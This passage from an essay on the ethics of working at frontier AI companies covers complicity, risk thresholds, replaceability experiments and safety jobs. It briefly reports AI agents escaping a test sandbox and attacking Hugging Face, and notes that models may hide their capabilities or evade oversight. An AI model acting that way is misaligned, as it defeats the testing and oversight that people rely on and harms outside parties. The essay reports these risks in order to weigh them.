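- Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can for decisions that risk disaster.
- Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
- If you race, decide in advance when and how you would stop.
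- Keep checking how close your rivals really are.
- Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing.
- Seriously try the alternatives, such as negotiation.
- Do not give power to people or institutions that nobody can hold to account.
- Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

Saunders thinks the safest default for a researcher who can't uphold these rules is to leave. His rules don't forbid anyone to join a race, but they are much stricter than a consequentialist's weighing of benefits against harms. He says that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a serious risk, though benefits ten times as large might. If Nora adds 1,000 expected deaths to prevent 1,200, her ratio is 1.2, which is close to the one he rejects.

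Most of these rules are for people who run companies. Nora can't decide when her employer would stop racing, but she can find out whether it has decided, and leave if it hasn't. Saunders did something like this at OpenAI. He proposed changes, felt that its leaders ignored him, lost trust in them and resigned. He reports that many, perhaps all, of the colleagues who had argued internally against releasing systems with the highest level of risk have left too. This is a difficulty for his default, because if everyone who holds such principles leaves when the company ignores them, only people who don't hold them will be left to make the decisions.

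### Whether to shame the people who stay

Anyone who believes that AI staff are doing work they must refuse, whatever good it does, also has to decide how to treat them. Some critics want to stigmatise them by calling them evil in public, ostracising them, and welcoming them back only if they quit and speak out against their employers. These critics argue that nobody will believe people who warn that AI companies are endangering everyone's children if those people stay friendly with the companies' engineers. They point out that campaigners stigmatised slavery and landmines. They also compare AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose products kill about 8 million people a year, whereas AI might kill 8 billion.

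A capabilities researcher at Anthropic replied that most people at AI companies are either ordinary people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good, or principled people trying to improve the world. He believes his own work reduces the danger, but puts the chance that it is a terrible mistake at about 25 percent. He thinks most of his colleagues don't violate a moral standard merely by taking the job, because they don't expect it to do the harm that critics predict. A critic answered that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility, since someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud still owes something to its customers. The researcher conceded that it could be fair to accuse AI staff of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious failing, but he still objected to calling them evil.

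Saying that the work must be refused is different from saying that the people who do it are bad, because a decent person can do forbidden work by mistake. Some of the AI industry's harshest critics accept this, and say that its staff are taking part in an atrocity without being evil people.

It is harder to say whether stigma would work. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people who made them, and he is presumably among the easier employees to persuade. But stigma might discourage graduates from applying even if it made current employees more resistant. The campaigns against slavery and landmines don't settle the question, because anyone could see the victims of those practices. Many AI employees don't believe there will be any victims. Whether a prohibition on such work can apply to someone who sincerely believes that depends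 partly on whose beliefs determine what counts as a wrong.

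## Whether building frontier AI is a wrong, and whose beliefs decide

Driving to work exposes other people to a small risk of death, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. If building frontier AI is no worse than that, there is no wrong for Nora to be complicit in. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a worse case of driving, in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

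You would refuse, but you wouldn't object to a manoeuvre that had a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing you, so the size of the risk matters. A risk is also harder to justify if the people who bear it have not agreed to it, if the benefits go to others, or if there is a safer way to get them, such as waiting for the bridge to come down. A risk with only one of these problems may not be wrong to impose. A surgeon may expose a patient to a large risk if the patient agrees. Motorists endanger strangers without asking, but most of those strangers also benefit from the roads.

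### How large a risk is too large

Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for one product. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction we would accept in exchange for AI's possible benefits. He puts his own at 2 percent, because humanity faces other threats that AI might remove. Häggström doesn't disclose his own parameter but thinks the actual risk is well above 10 percent.

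Like a test of marginal risk, a 2 percent limit fails if developers apply it separately to each new model. If each release carries a 2 percent risk and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. The limit would have to cover the combined risk from all the companies' models, which no single company controls.

A risk that nobody can measure is harder to judge. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not entirely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of them thought it wouldn't, and a report by three of them found ignition very unlikely, but its last sentence called further work "highly desirable". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report described the model as "probably not yet capable of" copying itself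 and gathering resources on its own, and added that fully characterising these risks would take more research. Häggström finds the two passages eerily similar. In both cases, people went ahead although they had admitted that the risk needed more study.

The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because the report he quotes dates from 1946, after the test. But his main point doesn't depend on the report. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who ordered the test did not know this. If they wronged anyone, they did so by ordering it on the evidence they had, and the good outcome doesn't excuse them.

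The physicists could calculate the danger from known physics, but AI companies rely mainly on testing their models. Häggström gives three reasons to distrust these tests. No one can try every situation a model will meet, a capable model may hide what it can do, and testing a model requires running it, which can itself be dangerous. An incident in July 2026 supports the third reason. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

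### Consent, benefits and safer alternatives

Unlike the taxi driver, who asked his passengers first, nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people about AI, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. Häggström takes a dilemma from Sven Ove Hansson, who has written on informed consent outside medicine. If everyone affected by a project can veto it, no large project can go ahead, including the kind that made the world rich. If they can't, some people bear risks they haven't agreed to. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead of consent from each person, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

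Polls can't replace such elections, but they offer the companies little support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans hold that view, while 8 percent think AI is developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A defender of the companies could reply that the elected president opposes slowing down, and that voters consent to many things through the governments they choose. But more than nine in ten of the people at risk live in other countries. A vote or poll that presented the odds alongside the promised benefits would be more informative.

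If the promises came true, most people at risk would share in the benefits, and the risk would be more like that of ordinary driving. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks of a world without poverty or disease, and Elon Musk of a "universal high income". But so far Americans are split almost evenly on whether AI is good for them personally, and 57 percent call it bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The promised income is also much less secure than the gains of the companies' shareholders, because nobody is obliged to pay it.

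There do seem to be safer alternatives to the present course. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. A catastrophe here means harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. But if precautions would also reduce larger dangers, part of the present risk exists only because companies haven't taken them.

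### The case for building anyway

Defenders of the companies can take the danger entirely seriously and still argue that people also die while we wait. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would end death from all causes as soon as it arrived. If we count only people alive today, a year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

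But the argument supports the present pace only if delay does little for safety. If ten more years of research reduced the chance of extinction from 20 to 10 percent, the delay would lose 600 million lives and save 800 million on average. Counting future generations would make waiting look far better. Many people also think that killing someone who would have lived is morally different from failing to cure someone. Some critics would rather spend the industry's money directly on medical research, which carries almost no risk of extinction. Others who share their fears doubt that money alone would speed up medicine so much. To settle this, we would need to know how much safer a year's delay would make us and how much sooner AI would bring the cures.

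Some researchers say nobody can learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them. The NDTV article compares this to spaceflight, where engineers can study safety from the ground but can't really test a craft without flying it. OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, learns from its faults and fixes them in the next one. That seems reasonable for faults that appear only in capable systems and do limited damage. But it doesn't justify training the next model before anyone understands the last one, and it can't fix a failure that kills everyone. This defence of building frontier AI would be stronger if safety methods developed on one generation of models kept working on the next without major changes.

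A careful developer might also lower the total risk by taking the lead from careless ones, but only if it is much safer than they are, not just more worried, as in the earlier example of three developers. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Anthropic may still be safer than its competitors, but his admission makes it harder to believe that it is much safer. Independent evaluators could test this if every company gave them the same access.

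Other scientists think the danger is small or too vague to assess. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could wipe us out with a designed virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He says that if this were easy, designing drugs would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, replies that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

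Xing gives a good reason to doubt one route to extinction, but there may be others. Khlaaf's standard is fair, though it applies equally to people who say there is no danger. Häggström thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model. If he is right, a lack of good evidence on either side is a reason not to release the model. Both sides could also record predictions of how the next few models will behave in controlled tests, such as how often the models will try to evade oversight, and later check who was right.

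### How defensible choices can add up to an indefensible race

Suppose two companies both sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe, and each trusts itself more than its rival. Each believes that a system it built in a hurry would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a system its rival built in a hurry would have a 20 percent chance. If both slowed down, each thinks the chance would be 2 percent. If both race, they are equally likely to win. These are the chances of catastrophe as each company sees them:

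| | The rival races | The rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | 15% | 10% |
| The company slows down | 20% | 2% |

If its rival is going to race, a company lowers the risk from 20 to 15 percent by racing too. Both companies can defend their own decision to race in this way, but neither can defend the race itself, because each would much prefer the 2 percent risk they would face if neither raced. A company has a good excuse if it has offered to slow down when its rival does and supports rules that would bind them both. A company that has never made the offer is helping to keep up the race that it uses as an excuse.

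The two companies' estimates can't both be right. If the first company is the safer one, the second raises the risk from 10 to 15 percent by racing, while honestly believing that it is lowering the risk. The industry's history makes such a mistake likely. In Häggström's account, people founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and later founded Anthropic and xAI because they distrusted OpenAI. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo says that senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and believe that stopping would make things worse.

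Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much of this is a coordination problem. According to SMARTmania, he says they could stop on their own. In the example, a company could reasonably stop on its own only if its rival would also slow down or was less dangerous than the company assumed. The surest way to find out how rivals would react is for a leading company to stop long enough that they have to choose whether to slow down too.

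### Whether a bar depends on what a person believes

Some argue that a deontological bar can't apply to AI staff who don't expect a catastrophe. Nobody would think it forbidden to work for a company that used AI to help puppies, so the bar Alexander was testing for must depend on a belief that the company may do great harm. Deontologists often care about what a person intends, and an engineer who sees no serious danger doesn't intend to risk anyone's life. On this argument, she breaks the bar only if she thinks there is a fairly high chance of great harm, though she needn't think the work is forbidden. If the danger alone were enough to forbid the work, the bar would just be consequentialism, which is concerned with what is true. The argument concludes that critics who think AI staff have false beliefs should say so rather than accuse them of breaking a rule.

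This argument overlooks rules that require people to take care. A man who fires into a hedge without looking breaks such a rule, even if he is sure that nobody is behind it. He breaks it whether or not he is right, so the rule isn't a form of consequentialism. It depends on what he had reason to think and whether he checked.

Suppose Nora and Omar do identical work, but Nora puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 15 percent and Omar puts it at 0.1 percent. The industry's work will cause an expected 1.2 billion deaths by her estimate and 8 million by his. Under Aaronson's limit of 2 percent, she should want the work to stop and he can accept it. But even Omar's figure is a thousand times the one-in-a-million risk that Häggström was unwilling to accept without good reason, so Omar still needs the argument about cures, or some other justification, for what he does.

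If only beliefs counted, the same code would be forbidden to Nora and permitted to Omar. She could make her work permissible by talking herself into his estimate, and a company could keep all its staff innocent by hiring only optimists. It makes more sense to judge the work by the evidence available to the people who do it, and to let their beliefs affect how much we blame them. Leaving aside any good that Nora and Omar do, there are four possibilities:

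| | The evidence supports about 15% | The evidence supports about 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nora believes 15% | The work is wrong, and she is reckless | The work may be acceptable, but she is willing to do what she thinks is a terrible gamble |
| Omar believes 0.1% | The work is wrong, and he is negligent if he should have known better | The work may be acceptable, and he deserves no blame |

### What staff and researchers believe

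To use the table, we would have to know what the evidence supports. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction, so people rely heavily on the judgement of those who work on the systems. Hubinger put it above 10 percent within the next decade when he publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger thinks current risks are low and that his figure is for a future without proper safeguards. Samuel Marks, the other colleague who backed Coxon, gave no number but wrote, speaking for himself, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

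Some estimates are much higher, but they are answers to different questions. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, which he calls absurdly high. Nanda was speaking to Palisade Research, a non-profit that interviewed current and former staff of three AI companies. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented in the interviews. These statements show that some well-placed people are seriously worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

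The latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has a much larger sample. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

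Respondents in the 2023 round estimated the chance of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the English wording quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This includes futures in which everybody survives but people no longer control anything important. The question set no time limit, so we can't compare the median directly with Hubinger's 10 percent for a single decade.

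According to the survey's report, the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less in these places. The respondents also answered before the events of 2025 and 2026. Question wording can change the answers a great deal. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't fully understand why.

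Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent poll of only 103 researchers, from October 2026. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and about 8 percent found it not at all plausible. A major risk could mean much less than extinction.

Individual estimates range from below 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks 10 percent within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. An anonymous survey asking all employees of the frontier companies about extinction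 by a fixed date would show whether Marks is right about senior staff, but not whether those staff are right about the danger.

### When ignorance is no excuse

Omar can't claim that nobody warned him, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By Lepora and Goodin's test, his ignorance counts against him if finding out was worth his time. A few weekends of reading is surely worthwhile for someone whose work might endanger everyone. But if Omar has done the reading and is still unconvinced, he disagrees with Nora, as some distinguished scientists do, and is not ignorant in Lepora and Goodin's sense.

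His salary makes that disagreement suspect, since changing his mind would be expensive. But money can also give people a reason to warn about a product's dangers, because such warnings can make it sound powerful. When Palisade's interviewers asked whether such talk was marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited people to be suspicious of her, because her company pays her. If senior staff do worry more, pay cannot simply make people complacent, since senior staff presumably have the most money at stake. They may worry more because they know more than their juniors. Or they may have joined early because they were already worried, in which case we learn little from them about how money affects beliefs.

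To judge whether Omar's ignorance is culpable, we can ask what he believed before the company made him an offer, whether he can state the case for a higher estimate in a form that Nora would accept, and whether the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind at all. The answers are a better guide than his salary. We can also ask what would raise his estimate above 0.1 percent. If he can't think of anything, he probably didn't base it on evidence.

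For some people the disagreement is about values, so better evidence of the danger would not change it. *Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers, argues that some people in the industry might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AIs. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us. The estimate is only a guess, and the commentary concedes that perhaps none of the influential staff it discusses would endorse extinction. Still, anyone who held this view could expect everyone to die and not consider it a harm. We might forgive Omar for an honest mistake about the odds, but we wouldn't excuse a taxi driver who jumped the bridge because he thought his passengers' deaths wouldn't matter much.

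## Whether it is an excuse that someone else would do the job

An engineer can accept that her work is dangerous and still say that someone else would do it if she didn't. This defence makes two claims, that the company would find a replacement and that she is therefore excused. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the losses of the energy company Enron, accepted the first claim but not the second. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had refused, Enron would have found another chief financial officer, "but that doesn't excuse it". He compared it to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it.

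No facts about Enron's recruitment could prove him wrong. A consequentialist needs such facts to judge Nora, but they rarely help her on Gardner's view and never on Kutz's.

Some people go further and argue that their replacement would be worse. In 2016, when members of the British Parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson replied that other Western countries would happily take over the trade with fewer scruples. AI companies make a similar argument about their rivals. Falk and colleagues accept that this can be a sound justification but suspect that it is often just an excuse.

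### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to have mice gassed. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying this way. Of the participants, 124 decided alone whether one mouse would die. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group had chosen. If any member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been gassed without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

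In another experiment, participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, one selfish choice destroyed all eight donations. The researchers then surprised most participants by asking them to choose again. These are the shares who took the money:

| | Deciding alone | Deciding in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% |
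| Charity, second round | about 40% | 70.8% |

Someone took the money in every group, so all the mice in the groups died and the charity got nothing from them.

The researchers also asked each group member how likely it was that the other seven would all refuse. People who thought it less likely took the money more often. Suppose that saving the eight mice is worth *c* euros to someone, and that she puts the chance of the other seven refusing at *p*. If she cares only about results, she takes the money when

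*p* × *c* ≤ €10

If saving the mice is worth €50 to her, she refuses the money when the decision is entirely hers, but takes it if she thinks the chance that the outcome depends on her is below 20 percent.

Falk and colleagues estimate from people's choices and expectations that only about 9 percent would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much people vary. If everyone had chosen as they would have alone, the chance that the seven others in a person's group all refused would have been about half (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52). Given how people actually chose, it was about 0.2 percent (0.414⁷).

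So the excuse was true, but largely because so many people acted on it. Engineers could end up in the same position. Suppose Nora stays because the next candidate would take her job, and he would take it because he expects the candidate after him to do the same. Each is right about the others, even if they all wish nobody would do the work. A consequentialist can still tell Nora that refusing alone achieves nothing, but she would be wrong to treat the others' willingness as fixed.

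Some people didn't use the excuse even when they believed it. In both experiments, about 18 percent of those who were certain their choice would change nothing still refused the money. In the charity experiment this was only three people out of seventeen, and some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

The experiment resembles the race between AI companies more than the work inside one of them. One reckless company may be enough to cause a catastrophe, just as one participant was enough to kill the mice, but one willing engineer can't train a frontier model by herself. Companies can also see what their rivals are doing. In a version of the charity experiment where people chose in turn and saw earlier choices, about 95 percent took the money once someone had destroyed the donation. Unlike the participants, engineers can talk to one another before they decide.

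### When the excuse loses its appeal

A clear social norm against the act may make the excuse less tempting. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied people who could turn down a selfish deal but knew that someone else might then take it. A 2017 version of the paper reported that participants didn't use the excuse if a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to use it if there was no such norm. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir claim only that their data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

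If they are right, critics who want to stigmatise AI work have a better argument than the comparison with landmines. Stigma might not persuade Nora that the work is dangerous, but it could stop a graduate from thinking he may as well take the job because someone else will. Scott Alexander thinks any norm against supporting AI companies has already broken down, so critics would have to build one almost from nothing.

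Giorgia Romagnoli presented less encouraging results at the University of Bologna. In an experiment she ran with colleagues, moral restraint disappeared in markets where people traded many units, mainly because traders reasoned that others would trade if they didn't. Changes in social norms did not explain the result. The traders also came to believe that other people were less moral than they were.

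The groups in Bonn made the opposite mistake. Half of the people deciding about mice thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that the other seven would all refuse, and 10 percent is about fifty times the true figure. People seem to be poor judges of what others would do in their place, and Nora may be too.

Nora may also have a motive to misjudge how replaceable she is. In a study of consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that excuses of this kind changed people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is and made behaving selfishly feel less wrong. However, Falk and colleagues found that 87 uninvolved observers predicted choices in the charity experiment about as accurately as the participants who had money at stake. An AI company could run a similar check by asking people outside the industry how quickly it could replace Nora and comparing their answers with hers.

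### People who avoid work that will be done anyway

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) found that many people still care about an act after learning that it makes no difference, although the mouse experiment might suggest that most stop caring. The researchers first compared Swiss pay data with people's ratings of how immoral various industries were. After allowing for differences between workers and jobs, they found that wages were 7 to 15 percent higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's immorality rating. This doesn't prove that the immorality caused the higher pay, so they also set up labour markets in a laboratory.

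In the first laboratory study, 240 participants competed for jobs as advisers. In some markets the job was to give honest advice, and in others it was to give dishonest advice that was likely to cost a UNICEF malaria fund money. Before the markets opened, participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying. Those who lied for profit later offered to do the dishonest job 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for everyone else. Pay for the honest job settled at around 2.9 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest job paid about 2.6 francs more.

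The people who held back may have hoped to reduce the number of dishonest messages. The second study removed that reason. Participants competed for jobs that involved spreading a false statement about gun violence and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Computerised workers filled any vacancies, so refusing could not reduce the number of jobs done. Whoever took a job could also pay a small sum to make it less harmful, so a person who cared only about results had good reason to apply. The more honest participants still tended to stay away, even though they could have truthfully said that the job would be done anyway.

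Schneider and colleagues conclude that these people didn't want to be involved in the work, whatever the consequences. They may have refused on principle, but they may also have been protecting their reputations, since the researchers showed participants' photographs alongside the jobs they had done. Williams would call the refusal self-indulgent if they refused mainly to look good.

If scrupulous people avoid harmful work, those who do it will tend to be less scrupulous. This seems to strengthen the case for Nora staying, because her replacement might take less care. But the second study also found, surprisingly, that people in the harmful jobs paid to reduce the harm more often than people in beneficial jobs paid to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues offer several possible explanations without settling on one. Nora therefore can't assume that her replacement would be careless,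 even if he had fewer doubts about taking the job.

High pay at AI companies does not prove that their staff think the work is immoral, because the companies compete for people with rare skills and many applicants believe they will do good. Applying these findings to AI would require asking candidates how they judge the work and comparing the pay they demand from a frontier AI company with what they would accept for similar work elsewhere.

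### What developers tell interviewers

In *Excuses, excuses*, Tricia Griffin and two colleagues review studies that asked AI developers about their responsibilities. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), they drew on twelve studies and identified four common excuses:

- Intentionality: the developer didn't intend the harmful use.
- Ignorance: nobody could have predicted it.
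- Compulsion: the company told her to do it.
- Inevitability: such harms are an unavoidable part of progress.

Two of these are close to the claim that someone else would do the job, though none is identical to it. A manager's instruction has much of its force as an excuse because the manager can give the work to somebody else. The claim that the technology is inevitable applies the same reasoning to the whole technology instead of one person's job.

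Griffin and her colleagues reply that developers often have some discretion, for example over a model's parameters, and that if a harm is unavoidable, that is a reason to reduce it. This is a good answer for an engineer whose system treats some applicants unfairly, because she can make it fairer. The answer is less useful to Nora if the danger comes from the model's capability, since her job is to make it capable.

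Griffin also interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate. She told Maastricht University that companies benefit from treating developers as "replaceable cogs" who don't ask ethical questions. Companies therefore have a reason to encourage the belief that anyone could do the work, whether or not it is true. Her research doesn't show how staff at frontier companies think about extinction. Griffin doesn't expect a robot apocalypse soon, and the harms she discusses include a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm wrongly marked parents as likely fraudsters.

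### How hard AI staff are to replace

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making his staff look valuable and loyal, but a company that offers even a fraction of that sum doesn't think the next candidate would do just as well. A researcher who uses such an offer to negotiate her pay will not be very convincing if she tells the public that anyone could do her job.

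But the offers don't show that the industry as a whole would struggle without her. Meta would be paying partly for her absence from OpenAI, and if she moves, the field has as many researchers as before. Ordinary posts also seem much easier to fill. Anthropic's staff has grown about fivefold since late 2024, so it can evidently hire people in large numbers, although we can't judge from this how good they are.

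The time a post stays empty would be more informative than the salary. Suppose forty equally productive people would finish a model in twelve months, and Nora leaves at the start. If the company takes six months to replace her, the model will be ready only four or five days late. On a team of four with the same schedule, her departure would cause a delay of six weeks. Losing a project leader who knows things nobody has written down could cause a longer delay, even with a replacement waiting. So the excuse is weakest for people who lead small teams, who are also likely to be among those with the most say in what the company does.

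Being hard to replace individually doesn't give staff much power as a group. Griffin describes AI developers as in high demand but with little political power, because they already have the pay and conditions that other workers form unions to get. Technology workers have sometimes jointly refused work, but without an organisation each has to guess what the others will do, much like the participants in Bonn.

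### When the replacement is a machine

A company may not need to hire anyone if an AI system can do the work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 80 percent of the code merged into its software in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and people still supervised the work. It also has a commercial interest in showing how much Claude can do.

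The figures suggest that if an engineer resigned, her colleagues could use Claude to take over much of her work before Anthropic had advertised her post. Her resignation would then cause less delay, and a consequentialist could expect less good from it. The figures don't mean that Anthropic could do without 80 percent of its engineers, since an engineer might spend a week deciding what to test and then have Claude write the code in an hour.

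If Nora spent the spring improving a model's ability to write code, and says in the autumn that the model would do her work anyway, she is relying on a fact she helped create. She has also made it easier for the company to do without colleagues who refuse. A consequentialist would ignore this history when deciding what Nora should do now, but it belongs in any account of what she has contributed.

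Automation could weaken a collective refusal even more than an individual one. In the earlier example, the company needed 801 of its 1,000 researchers for a training run, so 200 refusals would stop it. If AI systems let the company do the run with only 300 researchers, stopping it would take 701 refusals.

This changes if the company lays off most of its researchers. Suppose it keeps 320 and still needs 300 of them to direct and check the systems, so 21 refusals would leave it short. If each researcher has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that any one person's refusal is pivotal is about 5.5 percent, compared with practically zero for the larger staff.

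The people who remained would therefore have much less reason to say that they make no difference. A supervisor who refused to approve an experiment would hold up the work of many AI systems, and she might be one of the few people able to notice that something had gone wrong. The company could respond by training spare supervisors or letting AI systems check each other's work. It would also choose whom to keep, and might prefer people unlikely to refuse.

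## Whether safety work inside a company is complicity

Many people who fear advanced AI work for the companies that build it because they hope to make it safer. Piet, the alignment researcher, is one of them. His research may make him an accomplice, but Lepora and Goodin hold that other reasons can outweigh complicity, so he may still be right to stay.

### Which jobs to take

80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers, says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that a job at one of these companies may be the best option for some of its readers, but that some of the jobs could be extremely harmful. It suggests considering technical safety research, AI governance, the design of rules for releasing systems safely, and information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a model. People in these jobs can reduce the danger even if their company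 increases it overall. They often have better models, more computing power and more information than researchers outside.

The guide recommends avoiding nearly all the other jobs, including sales, communications and recruitment, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. These jobs all help the company succeed and so build powerful systems sooner. Among technical jobs, 80,000 Hours thinks making models larger probably speeds up development the most, and adapting finished models for customers speeds it up less. By this standard, Nora has one of the worst jobs in the company and Piet has one of the best.

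Some jobs are useful only at a responsible company. A press officer, for example, does good only if the company deserves good publicity, whereas protecting a dangerous model from theft probably helps at any company. 80,000 Hours also gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would do the job. A company presumably expects the person it hires to do the job better than the next candidate would, which is bad if the work is harmful.

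80,000 Hours last revised this advice substantially in August 2024, and it acknowledges that experts disagree about much of it. It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Critics have complained that its job board advertised product and support jobs at AI companies under the heading of AI safety, which, if true, blurred the distinction its advice depends on.

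### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025, Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker where he studied the risks of AI. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it. He holds that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In his view, the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, so a company can justify trying only by appealing to what others would build instead.

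He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He points out that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. He is also wary of expecting a company to do good things that would cripple its business.

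Carlsmith, however, thinks it might be permissible to work even at a company that did more harm than good. A new employee will, by default, add to whatever the company is already doing, but someone in a particular job may have the opposite effect. This seems right, since an employee who persuades a tobacco company to stop advertising to teenagers does good, even though the company may do enormous harm. But whether the work is permissible then depends heavily on the particular job, and Carlsmith supports his argument mainly with his intuitions about safety researchers he knows.

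His own job is to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He raises the strong objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such documents, so better instructions would do little to reduce it. He answers that a system might also cause a catastrophe by following badly written instructions, like the magic that granted King Midas's wish, and that the instructions could affect whether people use AI to seize power.

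One reader commented that the essay was a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for a treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But he thinks a pause would mainly buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that companies can themselves support restraint. This answers the claim that nobody should do safety work, but doesn't show that he would achieve less as a campaigner. He keeps the details of that comparison private, so other people can't check it.

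### What the company gets from safety work

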